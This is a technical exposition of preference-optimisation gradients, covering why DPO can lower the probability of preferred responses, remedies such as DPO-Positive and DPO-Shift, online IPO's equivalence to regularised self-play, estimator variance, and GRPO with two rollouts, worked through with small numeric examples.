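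A second mechanism favours responses that are already likely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) credits Ren and Sutherland with identifying this mechanism, called the squeezing effect. Suppose three tokens have logits that can change independently and probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, and a gradient step is taken to lower only the third. The step moves the logits along the negative of that token's score vector, which raises each of the other logits in proportion to its token's probability. The log-probabilities change at rates of +0.09, −0.72 and −1.80, so the middle token becomes less likely even though the step did not target it, and only the most likely token gains.

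If the winner and loser are alternatives at the same position, the winner's half of the DPO update cancels this side effect. Once the two responses diverge, the loser's remaining tokens appear in contexts that don't occur in the winner, so the winner's half can at best partly cancel the effect there. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that, as expected, the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both fell for Pythia-410M on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, while probability concentrated on high-confidence outputs.

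Jian and colleagues state as a theorem that when the winner's probability falls, the lost probability goes mainly to the most likely response. The formula for a third response does not support this in general, because ⟨g_z, g_w − g_l⟩ can also be negative for the most likely response. Their experiment used the question "11 × 12 = ?" with five correct and five incorrect answers sampled from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The training pairs excluded the model's most likely answer, which was not a preferred one. Its probability rose during DPO, but the correct answers also became more likely, so the experiment did not test the case where the winner's probability falls.

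Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to what the loss leaves unspecified. They show that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalises movement from the reference policy only on the responses in the dataset. At an optimum of that objective, a response in the dataset satisfies

r(y) − β( log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) + 1 ) = λ,

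where λ is at least the highest reward available outside the dataset. If some outside response has a reward at least as high as r(y), the left side can equal λ only when log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) is −1 or lower. Both responses in a pair then end with at most 1/e, or about 37%, of their reference probability. The outside response probably exists, since a prompt usually has only two responses in the data. The result shows that DPO's loss is compatible with a large fall in both responses, though not that gradient descent will produce one.

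### When a falling winner does harm

The preferred response is only the better of two and may still be poor. Under the optimal policy of the RLHF objective, a response keeps or gains probability only if its reward is at least β log Z. In the earlier example with three responses, B beats C half the time, yet the optimal policy at β = 1 cuts B's probability from 0.3 to 0.12 because A is better than both. A method that raised the probability of every winner would wrongly raise B's whenever B beat C. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a matching condition for one step of DPO, which raises a response's probability when its true winning probability exceeds the one that the current policy implies.

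The fall also matters little if the probability goes to equally good responses. A prompt may have thousands of acceptable answers, and users rarely need the exact wording in the dataset. Tajwar and colleagues found that DPO improved reward on AlpacaFarm more than fine-tuning on the winners alone, even though it made the winners less likely. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction following, since DPO has worked well there.

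The fall in probability does harm when the preferred response was already worth producing and the responses that gain probability are worse. Yuan and colleagues give as examples human-written demonstrations for mathematics or coding, and responses from a strong model used to teach a smaller one. The refusal experiment is another case, because most alternatives to refusing an unsafe request comply with it. A falling log-probability is therefore a reason to sample from the trained model and see which responses replaced the preferred one.

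### Changing the two coefficients

Most remedies give the two score vectors different coefficients. If the update is d_w g_w − d_l g_l, then for small steps

- the winner rises when ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ < (d_w/d_l) ‖g_w‖²;
- the loser falls when ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ < (d_l/d_w) ‖g_l‖².

Raising d_w/d_l makes it easier for the winner's log-probability to rise but harder for the loser's to fall. If the gradients of the two log-probabilities are (1, 0) for the winner and (2, 1) for the loser, the winner's rises only if the ratio is above 2, and the loser's falls only if it is below 2.5. At a ratio of 3, both rise at the same rate and the gap between them stops growing.

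In the table, σ stands for the logistic weight that each method computes from its own margin.

| Method | d_w | d_l | Ratio d_w/d_l |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | βσ | βσ | 1 |
| Added likelihood term of strength λ | βσ + λ | βσ | 1 + λ/(βσ) |
| DPO-Positive, winner below its reference probability | (β + λ)σ | βσ | 1 + λ/β |
| DPO-Positive, otherwise | βσ | βσ | 1 |
| DPO-Shift, with f between 0 and 1 | βσ | fβσ | 1/f |

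**Added likelihood.** This remedy adds −λ log π(w) to the loss. The term's weight in the gradient does not shrink as the margin grows, so late in training the update comes to resemble fine-tuning on winners alone. Tajwar and colleagues found that such fine-tuning made both winners and losers more likely. In runs by Yuan and colleagues with Mistral 7B, all four losses with an explicit term for the winner's likelihood consistently raised that likelihood. In the refusal experiment, the added term kept the refusal rate from dropping but raised it less than filtering did.

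DPO-Positive, proposed by Pal and colleagues, adds a term to the DPO loss that raises the preferred response's probability, but only when that probability has fallen below its value under the reference model. It therefore interferes less with pairs that DPO handles well, but a large weight λ on this term can still raise the rejected response's probability. Yuan and colleagues included DPO-Positive among the four losses they compared.

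In DPO-Shift, Yang and colleagues leave the winner's coefficient unchanged and multiply the loser's log-ratio by f. Smaller values of f made winners more likely but made the policy's implicit reward rank fewer pairs correctly. They scored 16 settings on MT-Bench, where a judge model rates answers from 1 to 10. Seven settings beat DPO with Llama 3-8B and three did with Qwen 2-7B. With Llama, a mild correction (f = 0.9) scored 6.74 against 6.51 for DPO, but a strong one (f = 0.5) scored 6.12. The gains from mild correction were small and uneven. In a separate run with f = 1.05, which strengthens the push against the loser, the model soon produced unreadable text.

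Filtering out pairs whose two responses have similar representations sets both coefficients to zero on those pairs and leaves DPO unchanged on the rest. Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, and refusal rates rose. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the rates fell again when they kept more. Computing the scores takes only one pass through the data, but getting the full improvement here meant discarding at least 85% of the comparisons.

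Yuan and colleagues also propose dividing each score vector by its length, which makes the ratio ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖. No inner product can exceed the product of the two lengths, so to first order a step with this ratio never lowers the winner's probability or raises the loser's. This requires computing two gradient lengths for every pair. Pipano and colleagues' SquaredPO instead gives each response its own β, which grows as the response's probability falls. The loser gets the larger coefficient if its probability has fallen further than the winner's, so the method does not guarantee that the winner's probability rises on any given step. In online training, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* adds a small constant to the coefficients of both responses.

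### Sampling pairs from the current policy

Sampling losers from the current policy should weaken the squeezing effect, because those losers are more likely to consist of probable tokens than losers from another source. In the example with probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, lowering the most likely token instead of the least likely one changes the log-probabilities at rates of −0.02, +0.17 and +0.09, so both alternatives gain. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this argument to explain why on-policy DPO often does better than off-policy DPO. It also reports a partial test, in which the model's confidence in other responses fell more slowly when the losers were made more likely before offline DPO.

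However, two samples from one policy may be very similar, which raises their inner product. This was a problem in the refusal experiment, where the pairs came from the model that DPO was about to train and were often two refusals. When Razin and colleagues instead used responses from a varied set of other models, with human labels, the preferred responses gained probability and refusal rates did not drop. Sampling from the starting policy therefore doesn't prevent the preferred response from losing probability if the samples are too alike.

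Those pairs stayed fixed during training, so the experiment does not show what happens when new pairs are sampled from the policy throughout. Tajwar and colleagues also tested online versions of DPO and IPO, which learned faster and reached higher reward than the offline versions on problems where good responses were initially unlikely. Higher reward does not show that the preferred responses in individual pairs became more likely, since a policy can improve by shifting probability to better responses outside the pair.

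Online training can correct catastrophic displacement. If probability moves from refusals to harmful answers, the policy starts to generate those answers, and a judge can rank them below the remaining refusals. A fixed dataset may never contain that comparison. The correction depends on the policy still producing some refusals and on the judge ranking them correctly. Each update is also still subject to the same inner-product condition.

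## The gradient of a preference model on freshly sampled pairs

DPO's contrastive update comes from a logistic loss on labelled pairs. When a preference model compares responses freshly sampled from the current policy, maximizing the policy's win rate also gives a contrastive update, without the logistic loss.

### The win rate against a frozen copy

The win rate of a policy π against an opponent π̄ is the preference probability averaged over one response from each:

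W = Σ_y Σ_y′ π(y) π̄(y′) p(y≻y′).

In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the current policy with its parameters frozen. If both copies changed together, W would stay at exactly 1/2 and its gradient would be zero, because the ordered pairs (y, y′) and (y′, y) are equally likely and their preference probabilities sum to one. For the same reason, W equals 1/2 at the start of every update, however good the policy has become, so measuring progress requires an opponent that stays fixed across updates, such as the starting model.

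With the opponent frozen, the trainable parameters affect only π(y). Write g(y) for the score vector of y. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) g(y), the gradient is

∇W = E[ p(y≻y′) g(y) ],

where y and y′ are independent samples from the current policy. This is the classic policy gradient, REINFORCE, with the preference probability as the reward. Every coefficient in it is positive or zero, so even a response that loses four comparisons in five gets a push upwards. Better responses get a stronger push, and because probabilities must sum to one, the weaker responses lose out on balance.

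Subtracting 1/2 from the reward gives losing responses a negative coefficient. It changes nothing on average, because the score vectors average to zero under the policy and so does any constant times them. Therefore

∇W = E[ ( p(y≻y′) − 1/2 ) g(y) ].

A constant of this kind is a baseline. Munos and colleagues subtract 1/2 to reduce the variance of the gradient estimate, so their method doesn't need a value function, a second network trained to predict the expected reward. Any constant would leave the average estimate unchanged, but 1/2 is the mean of p in self-play, so subtracting it centers the coefficients on zero. It fits less well against a weak opponent. Munos and colleagues trained one policy against the fixed starting model, and by the end the judge, PaLM 2, preferred the policy to that model 94% of the time. If the preference model used in training agreed, the coefficients would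 by then average about +0.44.

### From one score vector to two

So far only y receives an update, and y′ serves as its opponent. The two samples come from the same distribution, however, so exchanging their names cannot change the average:

E[ ( p(y≻y′) − 1/2 ) g(y) ] = E[ ( p(y′≻y) − 1/2 ) g(y′) ].

Since p(y′≻y) = 1 − p(y≻y′), the bracket on the right equals −( p(y≻y′) − 1/2 ). The gradient therefore has a second expression, −E[ ( p(y≻y′) − 1/2 ) g(y′) ], and the mean of the two expressions is

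∇W = ½ E[ ( p(y≻y′) − 1/2 ) Δ ],

where Δ = g(y) − g(y′) is the score difference. An update along this gradient raises the response that the preference model favours and lowers the other, with a strength proportional to the distance of p from one half. The contrast comes from the symmetry of comparisons. The derivation does not assume the Bradley–Terry model, and it holds for cyclic preferences as well.

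Converting the one-sided formula into the two-sided one requires both responses to come from the same policy. If y′ comes from an older or blended policy, swapping y and y′ changes the distribution of the pair, and the conversion no longer holds.

The preference model's outputs for the two orders of a pair must also sum to one. A network that reads the responses in sequence may violate this condition by favouring whichever comes first. By the same exchange of names, the two-sided update with an inconsistent output p̂ equals, on average, the one-sided update with the coefficient ½( p̂(y≻y′) − p̂(y′≻y) ). A constant bonus for the first position cancels in this difference but still adds noise to individual updates. Running the model in both orders and using half the difference removes this noise too, but requires a second evaluation.

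### The example with three responses

In the earlier example, π = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), A beats B and C with probability 0.8 each, and B and C are evenly matched. A response ties with an identical copy of itself, so its preference probability there is 1/2. The win rate of A against the policy is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.65,

and for both B and C it is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.35. Weighting the three win rates by the policy's probabilities gives 0.5, as it must.

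With one free logit per response, the gradient for a response's logit is its probability times the amount by which its win rate exceeds 1/2. That gives 0.5 × 0.15 = +0.075 for A, 0.3 × (−0.15) = −0.045 for B and 0.2 × (−0.15) = −0.030 for C.

The two-sided formula gives the same numbers as a sum over pairs. Each pair of different responses can be sampled in two orders, which cancels the factor of ½, so the pair contributes π(y)π(y′)(p − 1/2)Δ in total.

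| Pair | π(y)π(y′) | p − 1/2 | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.15 | 0.3 | +0.045 | −0.045 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.10 | 0.3 | +0.030 | 0 | −0.030 |
| B and C | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | +0.075 | −0.045 | −0.030 |

A gradient step with a learning rate of 1 raises the probability of A from 0.5 to about 0.528. The new policy then beats the old one 50.85% of the time. To first order, the gain in W is the squared length of the gradient, 0.00855, which agrees with the rise from 50% to 50.85%.

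### Adding the penalty for leaving the reference policy

Regularised self-play maximises W − τ KL(π, π_ref). The derivative of the divergence has two parts. One comes from the probabilities in the average and equals E[ log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) g(y) ]. The other comes from the logarithm inside the average and equals E[ g(y) ], which is zero. The regularised gradient is therefore

E[ ( p(y≻y′) − 1/2 − τ log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ) g(y) ].

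To make this symmetric, add τ log( π(y′)/π_ref(y′) ) to the coefficient. The extra term depends only on y′, which is independent of y, so its product with g(y) averages to zero. The two logarithms now form the log-ratio difference h, and the coefficient becomes

u(y, y′) = p(y≻y′) − 1/2 − τh.

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of u, because it reverses the signs of both p − 1/2 and h. The earlier argument then applies without change, and the regularised gradient, G, is

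G = E[ u g(y) ] = ½ E[ uΔ ].

At the start of training, h is zero for every pair and the penalty has no effect. As the policy moves towards a preferred response, τh grows and offsets more of p − 1/2. The update for a pair is zero when h = (p − 1/2)/τ and reverses direction when h exceeds that value.

### Why online IPO gives the same direction

IPO was originally an offline method. For a winner and a loser with log-ratio difference h, its loss is (h − 1/(2τ))². Online IPO applies the same loss to pairs sampled from the current policy and treats the sampling as constant when differentiating. Calandriello and colleagues prove in Proposition 4.2 that online IPO's expected update matches the regularised self-play update.

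A short calculation gives both the result and the constant. Hold one pair fixed and average the loss over who wins. With h measured from y′ towards y throughout, the average is

p( h − 1/(2τ) )² + (1 − p)( h + 1/(2τ) )².

Expanding the squares leaves h² − (2/τ)( p − 1/2 )h plus a constant. The derivative with respect to h is

2h − (2/τ)( p − 1/2 ) = −(2/τ) u.

Since ∇h = Δ, the expected gradient of the loss over all sampled pairs is −(2/τ) E[ uΔ ], or −(4/τ) G. Gradient descent subtracts this gradient, so online IPO moves in the self-play direction with a step 4/τ times as long.

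Calandriello and colleagues call the two updates identical, but their proof drops constant factors, so the updates are equal only up to a positive constant. Their Proposition 5.1 gives this constant as 2/τ, but its proof includes only the term in which the first response wins. The other term contributes an equal amount, so the constant should be 4/τ. With plain gradient descent, this affects the choice of learning rate: at τ = 0.1, online IPO takes steps 40 times as long as self-play with the same learning rate. The code they describe uses a simplified loss, −log( π(y)/π(y′) ) + τh² for winner y, which equals the IPO loss multiplied by τ, up to an additive constant. With that loss, the factor is 4 for any τ.

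The match depends on the squared loss. Its derivative is linear in both h and the label, so after averaging, the label contributes only p − 1/2 to the coefficient. In effect, IPO fits h to (p − 1/2)/τ by least squares. With a logistic loss, the coefficient contains σ(s) instead of IPO's linear term, so online DPO generally has different stationary points.

If the policy can represent any distribution, online IPO and regularised self-play both come to rest where

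π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( p(y≻π)/τ ).

Here p(y≻π) is the win rate of y against the policy. The policy appears on both sides of the equation, so the equation is a condition the policy must satisfy and can't be evaluated directly. Calandriello and colleagues identify the solution as the regularised game's Nash equilibrium, at which neither player can gain by switching policies.

In the example, the win rate of A is 0.3 higher than those of B and C whatever the policy's probabilities are. The reference policy gives A a probability of one half, so the odds of A against the other two combined settle at exp(0.3/τ). A ends with a probability of 0.574 at τ = 1 and 0.953 at τ = 0.1, while B and C keep their ratio of 3 to 2. Every u is then zero, which cannot happen with cyclic preferences. In the cycle from Munos and colleagues, each response beats the next with probability 2/3, and u is ±1/6 for every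 pair of different responses when the policy and reference are both uniform. The policy is still at equilibrium because the upward and downward pushes on each response cancel.

The equivalence also depends on sampling from the current policy. Munos and colleagues' Nash-MD-PG can instead draw y′ from a blend of the current and reference policies. Calandriello and colleagues propose IPO-MD, which draws both responses from the blend, and find that it has the same fixed points as Nash-MD-PG but a different gradient. Their formula for the IPO-MD gradient needs a correction because its proof assumes that the score vectors average to zero under the blend. With free logits, that average is the blend's probabilities minus the policy's, which is zero only if the two coincide. Keeping the log-ratio of y′ in the coefficient corrects the formula. This correction does not affect the equivalence of online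 IPO and self-play.

### The variance of one-sided and two-sided estimates

Training estimates these averages from a limited number of pairs. For one sampled pair, the one-sided estimate is u g(y) and the two-sided estimate is ½ uΔ. Both need two generated responses and a judgement of the pair. The two-sided estimate takes more compute because the backward pass has to compute gradients for both responses, but it may have lower variance, meaning here the average squared distance of the estimate from its mean.

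Calandriello and colleagues give a sufficient condition for this advantage. Their Proposition D.1 states that the two-sided estimate has no more variance than the one-sided estimate if

E[ ⟨g(y), g(y′)⟩ u² ] ≥ 0.

In fact the conclusion holds without the condition. Calandriello and colleagues do not state this stronger result, but it follows from the quantities in their proof. Let X be the one-sided estimate u(y, y′) g(y), and let X′ be the same estimate with the responses exchanged:

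X′ = u(y′, y) g(y′) = −u(y, y′) g(y′).

The average of X and X′ is ½ uΔ, so the two-sided estimate is the one-sided estimate averaged over the two orders. For independent draws from the same policy, X and X′ have the same distribution and hence the same variance. It follows that

Var( ½ uΔ ) = ½( Var(X) + Cov(X, X′) ).

The covariance between two quantities with equal variances cannot exceed that variance, so the right-hand side is at most Var(X). Under the condition in Proposition D.1, the covariance is zero or negative, so the variance falls by at least half.

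The reduction is exactly ¼ E[ u² ‖g(y) + g(y′)‖² ]. It is zero only if the two score vectors are opposites whenever u is not zero. This happens with two equally likely responses and free logits, because raising the log-probability of one response then lowers that of the other at the same rate.

In the three-response example at the start of training, the variances for a single sampled pair are:

| Estimate | Variance |
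|---|---|
| p g(y), without a baseline | 0.138 |
| ( p − 1/2 ) g(y), one-sided | 0.0194 |
| ½( p − 1/2 )Δ, two-sided | 0.0140 |

Subtracting 1/2 cuts the variance by a factor of seven, and using both responses cuts it by a further 28%. The condition in Proposition D.1 fails here because its left-hand side is −0.017, so the second reduction is less than half.

It is unclear whether the condition usually holds for language models. The mostly positive inner products in *DPO-Shift* seem to support it, but those pairs were not independent samples from the policy. For independent samples, each score vector has mean zero on every prompt, so the inner product does too. The condition then depends on whether pairs with similar score vectors have larger or smaller values of u². Similar responses are often similar in quality, which would make u² small for the pairs that help to satisfy the condition.

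Sampling a second independent pair and averaging the two one-sided estimates would exactly halve the variance but would require generating two more responses. The two-sided estimate has lower variance than this average only when the covariance is negative.

The one-sided estimate in this comparison includes the log-ratio of y′ in its coefficient, while the Nash-MD-PG estimate leaves it out. The two estimates are equal at the start of training, when all log-ratios are zero, and have the same mean throughout self-play. Averaging the Nash-MD-PG estimate over both orders cannot increase its variance either, but only the preference part becomes contrastive. The penalty part becomes a sum in which each response's coefficient depends on its own log-ratio.

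### REINFORCE with two samples

The two-sided form is not specific to preferences. Suppose each response has a reward r(y) of its own. REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline, or RLOO, samples several responses to a prompt and subtracts from each reward the average reward of the others. With two samples, each response is the other's baseline, and the estimate is

½[ ( r(y) − r(y′) ) g(y) + ( r(y′) − r(y) ) g(y′) ] = ½( r(y) − r(y′) )Δ.

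Replacing the reward difference in the RLOO gradient with p − 1/2 gives the preference-model gradient. RLOO also has the same expected gradient as self-play, for any preferences, if r(y) is the win rate of y against the current policy and is held fixed during the update.

The two updates can still differ on individual pairs. In the three-response example they agree on every pair, because the win rates of A and B differ by 0.3 and p − 1/2 is also 0.3. But under a uniform policy with the cyclic preferences, all three win rates are 1/2, so RLOO with win rates as rewards makes no update, while the preference-model update is nonzero for every pair of different responses and zero only on average.

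### GRPO with two rollouts

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method that developers often use on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. It samples a group of K responses, or rollouts, and gives each an advantage: its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) writes the objective without clipping, which practical versions use to limit how far one batch can move the policy. Apart from the KL term, the gradient of this objective at the policy that generated the group is the average of each response's advantage times its score vector.

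Suppose that m responses are correct and have reward 1, and the other n are wrong and have reward 0. The advantages are then √(n/m) and −√(m/n), and the gradient is

( √(mn)/K )( average g of the correct responses − average g of the wrong ones ).

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) derives this formula and concludes that GRPO and DPO combine the same kind of score differences with different positive weights. The combined updates can still point in different directions, because the direction of a sum depends on its weights.

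When one response is correct and the other is wrong, the advantages are +1 and −1 and the gradient is ½Δ, which equals the RLOO estimate for the same two rewards. If both responses are correct or both are wrong, there is no update.

GRPO with two rollouts no longer agrees with RLOO when rewards can take more than two values. The standard deviation of two numbers is half the gap between them, so dividing by it always produces +1 and −1, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the rewards were a preference model's p(y≻y′) and p(y′≻y), GRPO would therefore keep only the sign of p − 1/2. A pair at p = 0.51 would get as large a coefficient as a pair at p = 0.99, whereas the self-play gradient would give the second pair 49 times the coefficient of the first.

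Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, tested GRPO with two rollouts per problem, on problems whose answers are either right or wrong. They trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, in five combinations, and evaluated them on five benchmarks. Groups of two used 12.5% as many rollouts as groups of 16 (0.15 million instead of 1.2 million) and 21% of the training time, and kept 98.1% of the average performance.

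The 98.1% figure includes accuracy the models already had before training. In their results, single-attempt accuracy averaged over all runs and benchmarks was 22.4% before training, 38.3% after training with two rollouts and 39.4% after training with 16. By this measure, two rollouts kept about 94% of the improvement, which is still a large share for an eighth of the samples. However, the experiment changed more than the group size. Each batch held 512 rollouts in both conditions, so the two-rollout runs covered eight times as many prompts per update and made about an eighth as many updates. They also used a learning rate eight times as high.

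Wu and colleagues argue that GRPO works because it contrasts good and bad responses, not because a large group gives an accurate baseline. Part of their argument is that the score vectors of a correct and a wrong response are positively correlated, so subtracting one from the other removes shared noise. This argument cannot explain a reduction in variance on a single prompt. Given the prompt and the two labels, the responses are drawn independently, so their score vectors have zero covariance. Any correlation has to come from differences between prompts.

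Group size also changes the relative weight of prompts of different difficulty. Let q be the probability that a response to a given prompt is correct. Wu and colleagues show that the expected advantage of a response with reward r is r − q in groups of two and approaches (r − q)/√(q(1 − q)) in large groups. The factor 1/√(q(1 − q)) is 2 at q = 0.5, 3.3 at q = 0.1 and about 10 at q = 0.01. Large groups therefore put relatively more weight than groups of two do on prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Wu and colleagues treat this scaling as a design choice and leave open whether it helps.

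The practical drawback of small groups is that their responses often tie. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends two rollouts mainly for prompts with a pass rate of 30–70% and notes that below 10% both responses often fail. At a pass rate of 10%, both responses fail 81% of the time, and only 18% of pairs contain one success and one failure. A group of 16 contains both kinds 81% of the time. This advantage nearly disappears when the total number of rollouts is the same, because eight separate pairs include at least one mixed pair 80% of the time. Wu and colleagues make a similar argument about the chance of finding a correct answer over a whole training run, assuming that the policy does not get worse on the prompt. However, their two-rollout runs used only an eighth as many rollouts in total as their 16-rollout runs. In a longer comparison on one dataset, they replaced tied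 pairs with new samples, and two rollouts outperformed 16 in less time.

This version of GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, so the two coefficients are equal and opposite only when the responses have the same length. If a correct answer has 100 tokens and a wrong one has 400, each token in the correct answer gets four times the weight of each token in the wrong one, and the gradients from the opening words they share no longer cancel.

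## Where the DPO gradient and the preference-model gradient agree and differ

DPO and self-play both move the policy along the score difference Δ, and for any one pair they differ only in the number that multiplies Δ. When DPO learns from a label, its update always moves the policy toward the labelled winner. If a preference model supplies a probability instead, DPO's multiplier can take either sign, like the self-play multiplier, so the two are easy to compare.

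### Replacing the label with a probability

In their online experiments, Calandriello and colleagues count each sampled pair both ways. They weight the loss for "y wins" by p, the preference model's output, and the loss for "y′ wins" by 1 − p. With the DPO loss this gives

−p log σ(s) − (1 − p) log σ(−s).

The derivatives of the two terms with respect to s are −p σ(−s) and (1 − p) σ(s). Because σ(−s) = 1 − σ(s), they add up to σ(s) − p. The gradient of s is βΔ, so a descent step on this pair moves along

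β( p − σ(s) )Δ.

The multiplier is the difference between the preference probability and the probability that DPO computes from the policy. The next table lists it alongside the self-play updates, omitting positive constants.

| Objective, with pairs from the current policy | Update for one pair |
|---|---|
| Win rate, no penalty | (p − 1/2)Δ |
| Online IPO, or win rate with a KL penalty | (p − 1/2 − τh)Δ |
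| Online DPO | (p − σ(βh))Δ |

At π = π_ref, the log-ratio difference h is zero and σ(0) is 1/2, so all three rows become (p − 1/2)Δ. The rows are equal for every pair, so their averages over pairs are equal too. When online DPO starts from its reference policy, its first step is therefore in the direction that raises the win rate fastest.

After that step the rows separate, at first only slightly. For small s the logistic function is

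σ(s) = 1/2 + s/4 − s³/48 + …,

so DPO's multiplier is approximately p − 1/2 − (β/4)h. This is the online IPO multiplier with τ = β/4. The straight line is a good substitute up to a margin of about 1, where it gives 0.75 and the true value is 0.731. At a margin of 2 it gives 1.00 and the true value is 0.881.

Near the reference policy, IPO pulls back four times as hard as DPO at the same coefficient, which matters when comparing the two losses at equal settings. Calandriello and colleagues tried both losses at a range of coefficients and found that they behaved alike at small values, while IPO's score fell much faster at large ones. Among the values 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10, the best results came at τ = 1 for IPO and τ = 5 for DPO. DPO at 5 is equivalent to IPO at 1.25 by the factor of four, so the two best settings have nearly the same pull.

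Far from the reference policy the multipliers have different shapes. This table takes a pair with p = 0.8 and sets τ = β/4.

| Margin s | Win rate | Online IPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | +0.30 | +0.80 | +0.68 |
| 0 | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| 1 | +0.30 | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| 2 | +0.30 | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| 5 | +0.30 | −0.95 | −0.19 |

DPO's pull back towards the reference policy is at most 1 − p, because σ(s) never exceeds 1, whereas IPO's pull grows in proportion to the margin without limit. If a preference model wrongly gives a pair a probability of 0.99, DPO's pull back stays weak however far the policy moves, because its multiplier cannot exceed 0.01.

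### When the update lowers the preferred response

Suppose 60% of raters prefer y to y′, but the policy has already moved so far towards y that σ(s) = 0.7. DPO's multiplier is then 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, so the update lowers the probability of y relative to y′, even though most raters prefer y.

This step is correct for the DPO loss, because the target margin for this pair is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 and the policy's current margin is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Online IPO with τ = β/4 gives nearly the same multiplier, −0.11. The win rate alone gives +0.1 and would keep raising the probability of y indefinitely, because it doesn't penalize moving away from the reference policy.

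The reversal appears only in the average over labels, because each update in ordinary DPO training raises the response with the winning label. A win for y contributes +0.3 and happens 60% of the time, while a loss contributes −0.7 and happens 40% of the time, so the average is −0.1.

A response is usually compared with many others, so its update depends on its average result against them. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* gives the size of this update as well as the sign described earlier. The change in a response's log-probability is proportional to the gap between its true and implied winning probabilities, multiplied by how often it appears in the sampled pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the same sign condition. Both papers state that a response outside the sampled pairs keeps its probability, but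 with a softmax only its logit stays fixed and its probability can change, as with C in the three-response example.

### Where the updates stop

If a prompt has only two responses, each update stops when its multiplier reaches zero. The stopping points are

h = log( p/(1 − p) ) / β for DPO and h = ( p − 1/2 )/τ for IPO.

The table uses β = 1, τ = 1/4 and a reference policy that gives each response a probability of one half.

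| p | h, DPO | h, IPO | Final π(y), DPO | Final π(y), IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.600 | 0.599 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 1.20 | 0.800 | 0.769 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.96 | 0.990 | 0.877 |
| 1 | no limit | 2.00 | approaches 1 | 0.881 |

DPO and IPO have almost the same target for a mild preference, but their targets are far apart for a near-certain one. Raising the preference probability p from 0.99 to 1 barely changes IPO's target, but it changes DPO's from finite to infinite. DPO's result is therefore much more sensitive to small errors in a confident preference model.

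In practice, IPO's limit sometimes does little to restrain the policy. With β = 0.1 and τ = 0.025, every h is ten times its value in the table. At p = 1, IPO then stops at h = 20, where the policy almost never produces y′.

Calandriello and colleagues prove a strict version of the difference. Their Theorem F.6 considers a prompt with two responses and gives both losses the same coefficient. The stationary point of online IPO is then also a stationary point of online DPO only if p = 1/2. This result depends largely on the coefficients being equal. For any single pair, a different τ makes the two stationary points coincide: 0.247β at p = 0.6, 0.216β at p = 0.8 and 0.107β at p = 0.99. No single τ works for all pairs, so tuning τ cannot remove the difference when a policy learns from many pairs with different preference strengths.

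Theorem F.7 shows that if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the solution of the RLHF objective, π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) after normalization, is a stationary point of online DPO. At that policy σ(s) equals p for every pair, so every multiplier is zero no matter which pairs the learner samples. Offline DPO has the same stationary point for the same reason. (The theorem as printed attributes this property to offline IPO, but its proof is about offline DPO.) In the three-response example, online DPO at β = 1 ends with a probability of 0.8 for A, which matches the closed form. Online IPO with τ = 1/4 ends with 0.769.

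Neither endpoint is more correct in general. DPO's policy maximises reward minus the KL penalty, while online IPO's policy is the equilibrium of a game over win rates. Bradley–Terry rewards keep growing as preferences approach certainty, but a win rate cannot exceed 1. The reward is therefore the better choice for a developer who wants a response that wins 99.9% of the time to count for much more than one that wins 99% of the time. The win rate is better if the developer thinks this difference is unimportant or doubts that anyone can measure it.

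### What DPO learns when no reward fits

Bradley–Terry preferences let DPO set every multiplier to zero at once. Without them some multipliers stay nonzero, and training stops when they cancel. Write μ for the distribution that supplies the responses. With one free logit per response, the expected DPO update vanishes when, for every y in the sampled pairs,

Σ_y′ μ(y′)( p(y≻y′) − σ(s) ) = 0.

For each response, the policy's implied win rate averaged over opponents from μ equals the true average win rate, even when DPO cannot match the true win rates for individual pairs.

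For example, in the earlier case of a consistent ranking that no reward reproduces, raters prefer y₁ to y₂, y₂ to y₃ and y₁ to y₃, each with probability 0.8. The next table gives the probabilities that DPO implies after training, with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy.

| Pair | Raters | DPO, uniform pairs | DPO, pairs from the current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ over y₂ | 0.80 | 0.725 | 0.770 |
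| y₂ over y₃ | 0.80 | 0.725 | 0.630 |
| y₁ over y₃ | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.851 |

With uniform pairs, all three probabilities are wrong, but y₁ still wins 80% of its comparisons on average, y₂ 50% and y₃ 20%. Online sampling changes the solution. The final policy produces y₁ 68% of the time, y₂ 20% and y₃ 12%, so y₁ against y₂ is the most common pair in training. The learner fits that pair best, which makes its fit to y₂ against y₃ worse. If the preferences followed Bradley–Terry, the source of the pairs would affect only the path to the solution, provided that every response could appear.

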